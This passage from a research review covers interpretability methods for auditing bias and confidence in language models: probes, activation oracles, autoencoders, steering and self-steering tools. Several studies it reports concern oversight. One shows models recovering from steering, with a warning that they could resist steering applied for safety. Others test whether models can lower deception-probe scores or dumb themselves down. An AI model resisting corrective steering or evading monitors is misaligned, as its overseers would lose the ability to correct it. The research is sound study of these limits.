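If the auditor has no list, agreement among samples is the safest measure. Its calibration depends on the sampling temperature, which Torrielli and colleagues set by matching average agreement to accuracy on a few known cases (five secret words were enough). With more labelled cases, they could instead rescale the probability of a single answer and get similar results with a twentieth of the computation.

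Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, filtered answers by how many repeated samples agreed. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When at least 8 of 10 samples agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold, so an auditor would get no answer for the rest.

They also found that counting an oracle's yes and no answers can miss information in its scores. On a task about whether a model was flattering its user, an oracle that nearly always answered "No" had an accuracy of 50%. But the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

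An auditor who asks about gender can usually list the possible answers, and so can use the best method in the table. However, that method has only been shown to work for secret words, and the auditor would have to check its calibration on applicants whose gender is known.

### From an inferred attribute to a biased decision

For bias detection, translators are most useful when an attribute is implied but not stated, for example when a model infers an applicant's age or native language from writing style. If the descriptions repeatedly mention a non-native speaker, the auditor could next use matched applications to test for bias based on native language.

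Translators seem to be much worse at showing whether the attribute changed the decision. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and measured what happened when they edited the prompts. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked a strong model to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders as well.

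None of the tools improved the predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they named one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. In a hiring audit, such descriptions would mention a woman and a rejection, and the auditor would have to guess whether the two were related.

An autoencoder's descriptions may omit information that the activations contain. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, asked two open models survey questions with and without some pressure, such as a remark that most people had chosen option C. A classifier that read the autoencoder's descriptions identified the model's answer almost perfectly, but its AUROC for detecting whether the pressure had changed that answer was at most 0.601 on these questions. For one model and one kind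 of pressure, the classifier scored 0.577, while a linear probe on the same activations reached 0.859.

That probe had an advantage, because Sood trained it on labels from running each question both ways. It may also have learned which questions the model is easily swayed on. But the gap suggests that the verbaliser left out information it could have used. When Sood added a sentence to the descriptions saying whether the pressure had worked, the reconstructor did no better with a true sentence than with a false one. The training objective would then not reward the verbaliser for including that information.

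The reconstructor could still help with a causal test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude for an odd number but told it that even numbers would be rewarded, and Claude usually gave an even one. They took the description of an activation from the prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and rebuilt the activation from both versions. Steering with the difference between the two made Claude give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. An auditor could similarly change "female applicant" to "male applicant" in a description and see whether the decision changes. Such edits are imprecise. Changing the planned rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

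## Models that adjust their own internal states

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose how to edit a model's activations. A model might also adjust its own, but "self-editing" could mean three different things. A model may shift its activations because the prompt tells it to, as Lindsey's models did when told to think about aquariums. It may return to its task after someone else has disturbed its activations. Or it may call a tool that adds a steering vector to its own activations. A model could use such a tool without having either of the other abilities.

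### Predicting and controlling a score

In neurofeedback, people watch a display of their own brain activity, such as a circle that grows as the activity approaches a target, and learn by trial and error to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the technique to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They took short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour and labelled each one from the model's activations:

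1. Run the model on the sentence and average its activations at one layer over all the tokens.
2. Find the position of this average along a chosen direction.
3. Label the sentence 1 if the position is high and 0 if it is low.

One direction came from a logistic regression trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction along which they vary most at right angles to all the earlier ones. Most of the components had no obvious meaning.

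The prompt then showed the model up to 256 sentences with their labels, which were its only clue to the direction. In one task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. In another, it had to write a sentence that would get a given label. In the hardest task, the researchers supplied the sentence, and the model had to shift its activations towards a label.

The models' predictions improved with more examples. They were best for the moral direction, and better for components along which activations varied a lot than for those along which they varied little. The models could often write sentences that got the requested label. When the sentence was supplied, their activations shifted much less, and the shift was close to zero in early layers. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control a small part of their activations.

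But a model could do much of this without access to its activations. If the examples pair kind acts with 1 and cruel acts with 0, anyone who reads them can label the next sentence or write another kind one. Singh and colleagues, who call the method biofeedback, tested this explanation with two controls on Llama 3.1 models.

For the moral direction, the researchers shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in activation space, but one unrelated to morality. The models' accuracy at predicting labels computed from this direction fell close to what they would get by always giving the more common label.

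For the principal components, the researchers averaged each sentence's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer processes them, and trained linear probes on the averages. The probes therefore had information about the sentence's words but not about their order or anything the models computed from them. Given the same number of examples, the probes typically predicted the labels as well as the models did.

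The controls show that success on the original labels is no evidence that models have access to their activations. The results with shuffled labels don't prove that models lack access, though. An activation in the smaller Llama has about 4,000 entries, so a great many directions fit a few hundred examples. Finding an arbitrary direction would probably be hard even for a program that read the activations directly.

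A later study, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, 2026), has the same weakness. The researchers gave models a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the activations represented the stored fact and the false claim. They also had the models predict these strengths from labelled examples. Gemma 3 27B predicted the strength of the stored fact with 48% accuracy, while Singh and colleagues reached 57% with a probe that read only the input embeddings of two names, such as France and Rome.

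Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a representation of the false claim without changing the text, and the models' predictions shifted. The researchers took this as support for the view that the models monitor their beliefs. Singh and colleagues reply that a model could be computing its prediction from the names themselves, in which case changing the representation of a name would change the prediction whether or not the model monitors its beliefs.

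### Holding the text constant

The control tasks are open to a similar objection. When a model writes its own sentence, it may just be following the pattern in the examples. If researchers supply the sentence instead, this should not happen. But Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026) point out that the model may still be planning a kind sentence of its own, and its activations could reflect that plan even though the researchers supplied the words.

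Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the examples. Their models repeated one sentence for 50 turns and saw only a score after each turn. A probe estimated the probability $p$ that the sentence was, say, positive in tone. The score was $100p$ in one condition, $100 - 100p$ in another and a random number in a third. A model that could raise its score by changing its activations should increase $p$ in the first condition and decrease it in the second.

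On emotionally neutral sentences, $p$ rose in all three conditions, even with random scores. Without the random-score condition, the rise would have been mistaken for control. The researchers then compared the first two conditions at the final turn, using both the probe and the model's own judgement of the sentence. They found a significant difference in the expected direction in 45 of 120 tests, and the difference was always smaller than half a standard deviation. The effect appeared in 19 of 30 tests on Qwen3-8B but only 6 of 30 on the larger Qwen3-32B.

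Some of these differences may arise without control, because a high score resembles praise, and praise might make the model represent the whole conversation as more positive. In the first condition this would raise $p$ and therefore the next score, while in the second it would lower the next score, so the two conditions would diverge. Significant results were most common for sentiment (24 of 40), which fits this explanation, but Aoki and colleagues did not test it.

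Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, kept the scoring rule the same and changed the instruction, telling the model either to maximise or to minimise the score. They used 42 measures of a model's activations, most of them chosen to have no obvious link to the meaning of the text. They calculated

$$D = \bigl(y_{\max}^{\text{real}} - y_{\max}^{\text{random}}\bigr) - \bigl(y_{\min}^{\text{real}} - y_{\min}^{\text{random}}\bigr)$$

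where $y$ is the measured value under each instruction, with real or random scores on display. If real scores shift the activations equally under both instructions, the shift cancels out. On the scale they used, 98% of ordinary sentences fall within a range of 100 points.

In the first experiment, one model wrote the sentences and the score came from the activations of either that model or a different one. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the requested direction. It moved other models' scores by similar amounts, although it had no access to their activations. It had apparently learned from the scores which sentences moved them in that direction.

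The second experiment kept the sentence fixed, so only the model's processing of it could change. After 30 turns, three of the ten models showed an effect. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest $D$, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. $D$ was within 0.2 points of zero for the other seven. Explaining how the score worked made no difference for the two Qwen models. When the score came from probes that monitor for traits such as deception, no model lowered it as instructed.

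A few models seem to have some control over their activations, but the effect is tiny. All the models had 9 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. An instruction that names the concept is also easier to follow than a bare score. Baldelli and colleagues cite work by Kowalski and colleagues in which almost every model strengthened a concept in its activations when told to think about it while copying a sentence. When told not to think about it, the models weakened the concept only to its level when the prompt didn't mention it.

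Reducing bias would require more than that, because the model would have to suppress a concept that its input keeps evoking. The copied sentence was unrelated to the concept, whereas a woman's name on a résumé could lead the model to represent gender at every layer. None of these experiments tested whether a model can suppress a concept in that situation.

### Recovering from a disturbance

A model might correct itself without instructions to do so. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while they strengthened a sparse autoencoder feature for body positions. The model began with instructions for standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a real explanation of probability. The steering was still active, and the corrected answer contained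 a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

The researchers gave five models 38 questions of this kind and steered each answer with a randomly chosen, unrelated feature. They set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another model split each answer into attempts at each explicit restart and scored each attempt. The researchers counted an answer as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

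| Llama-3.3-70B | Answers with a restart | Answers that recover |
|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 0% | 0% |
| Steered | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steered, with 26 features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steered, with a prompt to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The four smaller models recovered in fewer than 1% of answers. McKenzie and colleagues found the 26 features by pairing questions with either their own answers or answers to other questions and looking for differences in feature activity. Setting these features to zero cut restarts by 25%. Doing the same to random features of similar activity did not reduce recoveries, so the effect is specific to this set. But only about half of the 26 were more active on mismatched answers; the rest were more active on matched ones. The researchers don't claim to have found a complete monitoring circuit.

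A model might restart its answer because it detects the disturbance in its activations or because it reads the strange text it produced. To separate these explanations, the researchers copied the beginnings of off-topic answers into a model they weren't steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. Its restarts succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% for the steered model. Reading the text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes the mistake harder to detect and to correct.

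Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. With no earlier text to build on, the steered model scored 8.7 for relevance. After a relevant passage written without steering, it scored 30.4. The text it wrote after its own corrections scored 54.5. Relevant context therefore accounts for

$$\frac{30.4 - 8.7}{54.5 - 8.7} = 0.47$$

or about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, which could guide the model better than an ordinary passage, or from an internal process that counteracts the steering.

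McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model with this ability might also resist steering applied for safety, though they tested only harmless distractions. An edit such as the one Karvonen and Marks used against bias would give the model much less to react to, because it leaves the text fluent and relevant. But the bias itself also gives the model little to react to. If a model rejects a woman and gives a sensible reason, nothing in the text looks like a mistake. Prompting the model to get back on track would probably not help either, since it would have no sign that it had strayed.

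### Self-steering tools and placebos

A tool gives a model much more power over its activations than an instruction does. Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute built such tools during a two-to-three-day hackathon and described the results in *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (June 2026). They gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B a library of 40 steering vectors for emotions, ways of thinking, real and fictional drugs, and other traits. To make each vector, they subtracted the average activation on neutral stories from the average on about 150 stories told by a narrator in the relevant state. One tool let the model apply any vector at a dose it chose, and a second cleared the effects.

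When free to use the tools as they liked, both models most often chose the vectors for "creative", "focused" and "curious". In early versions of the experiment, models often applied vectors so strongly that they got stuck repeating text and could no longer call the tool to remove them. Black and Bloom added a monitor that intervened when this happened. Any real use would need a similar limit outside the model's control.

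They then tested whether the models could identify a vector whose name was hidden. Much as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had done, they steered only an earlier part of the conversation, which had fixed wording, then had the model choose from ten descriptions. In the control, they removed the effects of steering from the stored results of that earlier part. The average probability of the right description was 8.2 percentage points higher than in the control for the 8B model and 14.3 points higher for the 32B model. About 4.5 points of the 32B model's gain came from adding an essay arguing that models can introspect.

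The control was near 10%, the level expected from guessing, and even the larger model assigned only about a quarter of its probability to the right description. Lederman and Mahowald's objection to the earlier experiment also applies here, because the persisting shift may by itself favour the matching description.

In about 1,000 runs on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, neither model used the tools to apply a vector unless the prompt required it. When it did, they mostly chose vectors such as "focused" and "creative", which lowered the 8B model's accuracy by up to 42 percentage points and left the 32B model's almost unchanged. The "focused" vector comes from stories about focused narrators, so there is no reason to expect it to improve a model's arithmetic, despite its name.

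Black and Bloom found that models sometimes applied vectors to their own internal states without being asked when a simulated user rejected every answer, right or wrong, for five rounds. Qwen3-8B did so in 68% of runs with a sarcastic user, but in only about 10% with a neutral or aggressive one. Qwen3-32B's rate stayed below 10% with every tone. Qwen3-8B's second most common choice was a vector called "dumbed_down", which it had never picked when free to explore. The first vector a model picks in a run can depend only on the conversation and the prompt's description of the tools, because no vector has acted yet.

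The most useful part of the study for later work is its placebo arm, in which the tool appeared to work but added nothing to the activations. The models often wrote as if it had worked, and Qwen3-32B imitated intoxication. They have presumably learned from many human accounts how people write about drugs, so a name is enough to produce the description. Comparison with the placebo also showed that steering had some real effects. Qwen3-8B chose vectors for unpleasant states about three times as often when the vectors worked as when they didn't. Qwen3-32B showed no clear difference.

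Black and Bloom thought they were the first to let a model adjust its own internal states, until a reader pointed them to *Persistence and Introspection of Emotion Features*, published in April 2026 by Sauers and colleagues. That group gave the model Kimi K2 a tool for steering itself with a sparse autoencoder feature, and told it to ignore the subject matter of its text and rate its emotional state from 0 to 100. Calling such a tool gives the model information about what rating the researcher expects, so the rating is weak evidence without a placebo for comparison.

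### What a test on confidence or bias would need

No published study seems to have let a model edit its own states to correct its confidence or reduce its bias. In the closest work on confidence, the researchers' software decides whether and how much to edit. Miao and Ungar's *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) describes a probe that estimates whether a model is wrong when it says "yes" to indicate confidence in a mathematical answer. The software then adjusts the outputs of some attention heads (the units of the attention mechanism) in proportion to that estimate. This removed many unjustified expressions of confidence and kept most of the justified ones.

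To test self-editing, researchers could give a model a tool that lowers its stated confidence and let the model decide when to use it. In the earlier example, a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right. It might use the tool on 40 of them, lowering its stated confidence in those to 40%. If 16 of those 40 answers are right, along with 54 of the other 60, its stated confidence matches its accuracy in both groups.

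| Edit | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None: 90% on every answer | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The same for every answer: 70% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 40% on the answers the model chose | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 40% on 40 answers chosen at random | 0.27 | 0.50 |

*Hypothetical figures; the last row gives the expected result.*

The last two rows use the same edits and have the same average confidence of 70%. They differ only in which answers receive the edits, so comparing them would show whether the model chose those answers well. A model that lowered its confidence on every answer would improve its average calibration without using any information about individual answers.

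The test would also need a placebo arm, in which a tool with the same name does nothing. After calling a tool for lowering confidence, a model may state a lower number because that is the expected result. If the placebo also lowered the Brier score to 0.15, the model would have chosen well, but changing its activations would have contributed nothing.

A second model could choose the edits from the questions and answers alone, as Baldelli and colleagues had one model write sentences for another. If the second model's choices worked equally well, the first model's choices would not be evidence that it had special access to its own states.

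A model with such a tool would probably solve a problem and adjust its confidence in the same response. Miao and Ungar compared the directions for stated confidence and accuracy in a Qwen model. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one response, they were largely opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Researchers would therefore have to tune the tool under the conditions in which the model will use it.

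We must judge an adjustment by something the model doesn't control, such as an answer key when the adjustment is to confidence. The placebo results show that we can't rely on the model's statement that it now feels more cautious. A probe along the edited direction would be no better, because the edit moves the activation along that direction whether or not the stated confidence becomes more accurate.

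For bias, the experiment would measure the model's decisions on matched résumés, each shown in a separate conversation so that the model can't remember its first decision and match it. The placebo would be especially important here, because the name of a tool called "neutralise gender" also works as an instruction not to discriminate, and reading it could lead a model to reduce the gap in its decisions even if the tool did nothing.

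Researchers would also have to record which résumés the model edits. In the earlier example, the group averages were +3 and −1 along the gender direction, with a midpoint of 1. A model that edited only women's résumés would shrink the distance between the groups from 4 to 2. Editing every résumé would remove the difference along that direction, and a few lines of the employer's code could do that without giving the model any choice.

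## Why an internal readout is not ground truth

Tests of self-editing need an answer key or matched résumés because a readout can change while what it is meant to measure stays the same. This problem also affects models that never edit themselves. Treating a probe's score, a translator's description or a model's own report as the truth about the model requires several assumptions, most of which have failed in at least one experiment.

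### What the labels measured

A probe learns to reproduce its training labels, including their errors. Suppose a hospital trains a correctness probe on medical questions, using an answer key based on an outdated guideline that recommends drug A. The probe learns to give drug A a high score. Held-out questions won't expose the mistake, because they are graded with the same key. A second probe at another layer won't provide an independent check either, because it will learn from the same key and agree about drug A.

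Bias labels often differ from what an employer wants to know. The classifier in *FairSteer* learned to recognise benchmark answers that matched a stereotype, and the one in *BiasGym* learned from paragraphs another model wrote. Both may measure what their labels describe without showing whether a name changed a hiring decision.

A correction can also be tested with the same definition of bias it was built on. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues corrected word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. They defined a word's gender bias as its position along the direction from "she" to "he", and set that position to zero for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". By their definition, the bias disappeared. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 5,000 words that were most biased before the correction, trained a classifier on the corrected vectors of 1,000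 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. The classifier predicted each word's original gender association with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98% for the uncorrected vectors. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but doesn't determine it.

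A probe can also score well because it has enough capacity to memorise the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

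| Probe on activations from ELMo, an early language model | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the larger one can learn nearly anything about a word, so its success is weaker evidence that the activations represent grammar. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but less selective on the first (26.0 and 31.4).

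*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels always reflects the probe's capacity, since the activations may already make words easy to tell apart. Some recent controls target a specific shortcut instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

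To check whether a hiring bias detector merely recognises borderline candidates, an auditor could train a second detector on the same labels, shuffled among candidates who were equally close to getting an interview. Only the original detector's advantage over this control would be evidence that it detects more than that.

### Information the model doesn't use, and routes the probe doesn't read

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) counts a model as encoding group membership if a classifier can predict it from the model's representation better than chance. By that standard, most models given a name probably encode gender, but this doesn't show whether their decisions depend on it.

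Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 mortgage applications, each in two versions, one with a typically white name and one with a typically Black name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decision differed in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black name, a split consistent with chance. But the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from nearly zero in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last. An auditor who looked only at activations might have reported discrimination that was absent from the outcomes. Activations in general also get longer in later layers, so the absolute growth overstates the change. The difference was about 1% of their size both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer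 46, where it peaked.

A model can also fail to use information about the right answer that its activations contain. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials in which a model had to pick one of about 50 candidate values and chose wrongly. A linear probe on the last layer still identified the right value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. So even when a correctness probe finds the right answer in the activations, the model may not give it.

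Much of what a probe reads may not affect the model's behaviour, even when the probe's direction does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B after telling the model to judge factual statements deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how strongly the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings.

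The researchers then removed groups of features and counted how many answers switched between "True" and "False". Removing features that were on both lists changed 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe-only features had the largest effect on the probe's own score, so the score could change a lot while most answers stayed the same. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds, removing the shared features still changed more answers than removing the probe-only ones, but the gap was smaller (10.5% against 5.9%). Removing the shared features didn't make the model more honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of the facts.

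A behaviour can also depend on something a probe barely detects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes an image model that counts objects. In its middle layers, swapping certain activations changed the count, even though probes could recover little information about the count there. In the last layer, probes could easily recover the count from the same image regions, but swapping the activations had no effect. In language models, *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that an association with biased behaviour remained after the neurons most active on cues to race and ethnicity had their sign reversed. A detector that monitored only those neurons would miss the source of the remaining association.

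Methods for erasing an attribute have improved since Gonen and Goldberg's critique. The usual linear method, LEACE, makes an attribute unreadable to linear probes, but *MANCE* (2026) found that other classifiers still beat chance by about 18 percentage points on average across its language tests. Its own non-linear method reduced gender prediction to chance in 12 of 13 models when up to 5 points of damage to other information was allowed, but in only 3 of 13 when the limit was 1 point. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a better trade-off on short biographies. After its edit, a classifier predicted a person's gender at about chance but still identified their profession 74% of the time.

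These results show only that particular classifiers failed, and a stronger one might succeed. Successful erasure also doesn't guarantee fair decisions. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* argues that removing demographic information can itself create bias.

### What an edit proves

Editing a direction in a model's activations directly tests whether that direction affects the model's decision. If the decision changes, the direction can influence it, but it takes more evidence to show that the model normally relies on the direction or that the direction represents what its name suggests.

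Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applications with white names and steered the model's activations towards the average for Black names. In the middle layers, at a strength of 40, nearly every approval became a denial. They concluded that the model suppresses a bias that remains relevant to its decisions. But changing the name on an application shifts the activations by the average difference, which is a strength of 1, and approval rates were equal at that strength. At a strength of 40, the added vector is about 40% as large as the activation, so the experiment shows how the model responds to a far stronger signal than a name produces.

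The effect was also mostly in one direction. Steering denied applications from Black names towards the white average produced few approvals. This could be a racial asymmetry, or a large disturbance may make the model more likely to deny applications, which is its more common answer. As a placebo, the researchers steered with differences between names of the same race, which changed far fewer decisions. That supports the racial explanation, but those vectors were also much shorter, so the same multiplier changed the model's internal state less. Placebo vectors of equal length would separate the two explanations better.

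Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, give a clearer example of a direction that changes a model's decisions when steered but that the model doesn't seem to use ordinarily. They built an expertise direction by subtracting the average activation for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from the average for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years". Steering Llama 3 8B away from expertise cut the share of candidates it would hire from 95.3% to 41.2%, but its unedited decisions seemed to rest on other attributes of the candidates. In two Gemma models, the decisions did vary with the candidates' expertise scores.

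The paper also found that mentioning a user's race or gender shifted the expertise score in cases where the difficulty of the model's answers hardly changed. It counts any such shift as bias, because neither attribute is relevant to competence. An employer who cares about outcomes could treat this as a reason to test more tasks, but would still have to find a decision that the shift changes.

The name of a direction is hard to confirm from behaviour because different vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show why. For small edits, a matrix $J$ approximates how a change in the activation changes the output. If $v$ is a steering vector and $v_0$ is any vector that $J$ maps to zero, then

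$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

The vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ point in different directions but produce the same output, and there are usually infinitely many choices of $v_0$. The researchers also derived vectors for five traits, such as politeness, by two methods. The vectors from the two methods had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their effects on the text differed little. When vectors that point partly in opposite directions have similar effects, neither may have done much, so the algebra supports the argument more firmly than this experiment does.

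According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a model can represent a concept in a form that isn't aligned with its output, and steering then has no effect. So an auditor who steers along a gender direction and sees no change can't conclude that the model lacks information about gender.

### A route that opens only under intervention

An edit can even produce exactly the expected behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a tiny network that copies its input $x$. The network computes three hidden numbers and combines them:

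$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The first number varies with the input but has a weight of zero, so it is disconnected. The second has a nonzero weight but its value is always zero, so it is dormant.

Now suppose a researcher suspects that the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ carries the input. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1, which gives $(1, 0, 1)$, and replaces its position along the direction with the position from a run on 5, which gives $(5, 0, 5)$. The two positions differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patched activation is

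$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3, 2, 1)$$

The output is $0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5$. The patch works perfectly, even though $h_3$, which actually carries the input, is still 1. The disconnected number differed between the runs, and the patch moved that difference into the dormant number.

Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in language models. They warn especially about methods that search for the subspace that best changes the output, because these methods can find a combination of this kind. Nguyen and Tan used roughly this approach when they trained their race subspace to reproduce the effect of changing a name. Karvonen and Marks calculated their directions from group averages, without using any decisions, and edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely.

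Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed one such search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by splitting a direction into a part that later weights ignore and a part that can affect the output. They suspect an illusion if patching the second part alone has a much smaller effect than patching the whole direction. Wu and colleagues applied this test to $(0, 0, 1)$, the obviously correct direction in the toy network. Patching the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching the second part alone changes it only to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

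They also consider the evidence from real models weak. In one of the main experiments, on GPT-2, patches in the suspected layers changed the answer as predicted at most 4.2% of the time. They see such effects as facts about how networks distribute information, which interpretability methods ought to find.

The two groups agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what it means, which depends partly on the purpose of the edit. An employer who only wants to remove a gap can use an edit that works through a dormant route, if it works reliably on new applicants. An auditor who wants to explain why the model rejected someone last month can't use that edit, because the route was inactive when the model made the decision.

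*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural activations with edited ones and found that three common editing methods all push activations outside their usual range. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both ordinary, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others activate pathways that natural inputs don't, and can make a wrong explanation of the model look right. Grant and colleagues used an extra training term to reduce the departures in a 7-billion-parameter model without making the interventions less accurate, and present this as a first step.

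### Asking changes the state

Researchers can record a model's activations without disturbing them, but to get a report from the model, they have to ask it a question, which becomes part of its input.

In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) had small open models hold ten-turn conversations with a simulated user about everyday matters such as meal planning. At each turn, the model rated from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. The most probable digit was nearly always the same, so Martorell averaged all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. A probe for each trait took its reading from the model's previous reply, before the model was asked for a rating.

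In the first version of the paper, Martorell concluded that numerical self-reports could complement probes as a way to track a model's states. In Llama 3.2 3B, the self-reported ratings rose with the probe scores, which accounted for 12 to 54% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the trait. Steering along a probe's direction also changed the rating as expected.

The current version, by Martorell and Bianchi, reaches a much more negative conclusion. Asking any question shifted the probed state, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Probe scores taken before the question explained only 2.0% of the variance in the ratings, while scores taken after it explained 13.6%. The two versions cover different sets of models and analyse the data differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Steering still changed the ratings, so the ratings do depend on the activations, but mostly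 on activations that the question had already altered.

The ratings were also not specific to the trait in question. A model's rating of its own happiness, for example, was often more closely related to the probe for another trait than to the probe for happiness. A model's ratings of itself correlated with its ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) almost as strongly as with its ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44), even though the model and "the assistant" are arguably the same subject. Models with up to 27 billion parameters were no better at reporting the specific state they were asked about. The probes are imperfect too, and after the question they may partly detect the number the model is about to give. Martorell and Bianchi advise against using a self-report to measure a state unless someone has shown that it tracks the state from before the question.

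In a transformer language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a question can't alter the activations computed for the text before it. An auditor can therefore record the activations at the moment of decision and question the model afterwards. This order matters when testing for bias because a question such as "Did the applicant's gender affect your decision?" mentions gender. A probe or translator that reads the activations after the question may find gender there even if it played no part in the decision.

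A report can also change while the state it describes stays much the same. Macar and colleagues' constant vector made Gemma report more injections but left the underlying computation largely intact. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that self-reports depend heavily on a reporting threshold set by chatbot training. Two models may therefore answer a question about bias differently because their thresholds differ.

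### False alarms when bias is rare

Suppose 50 of an employer's 1,000 decisions are biased, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the biased decisions and 90% of the unbiased ones.

| | Biased | Not biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

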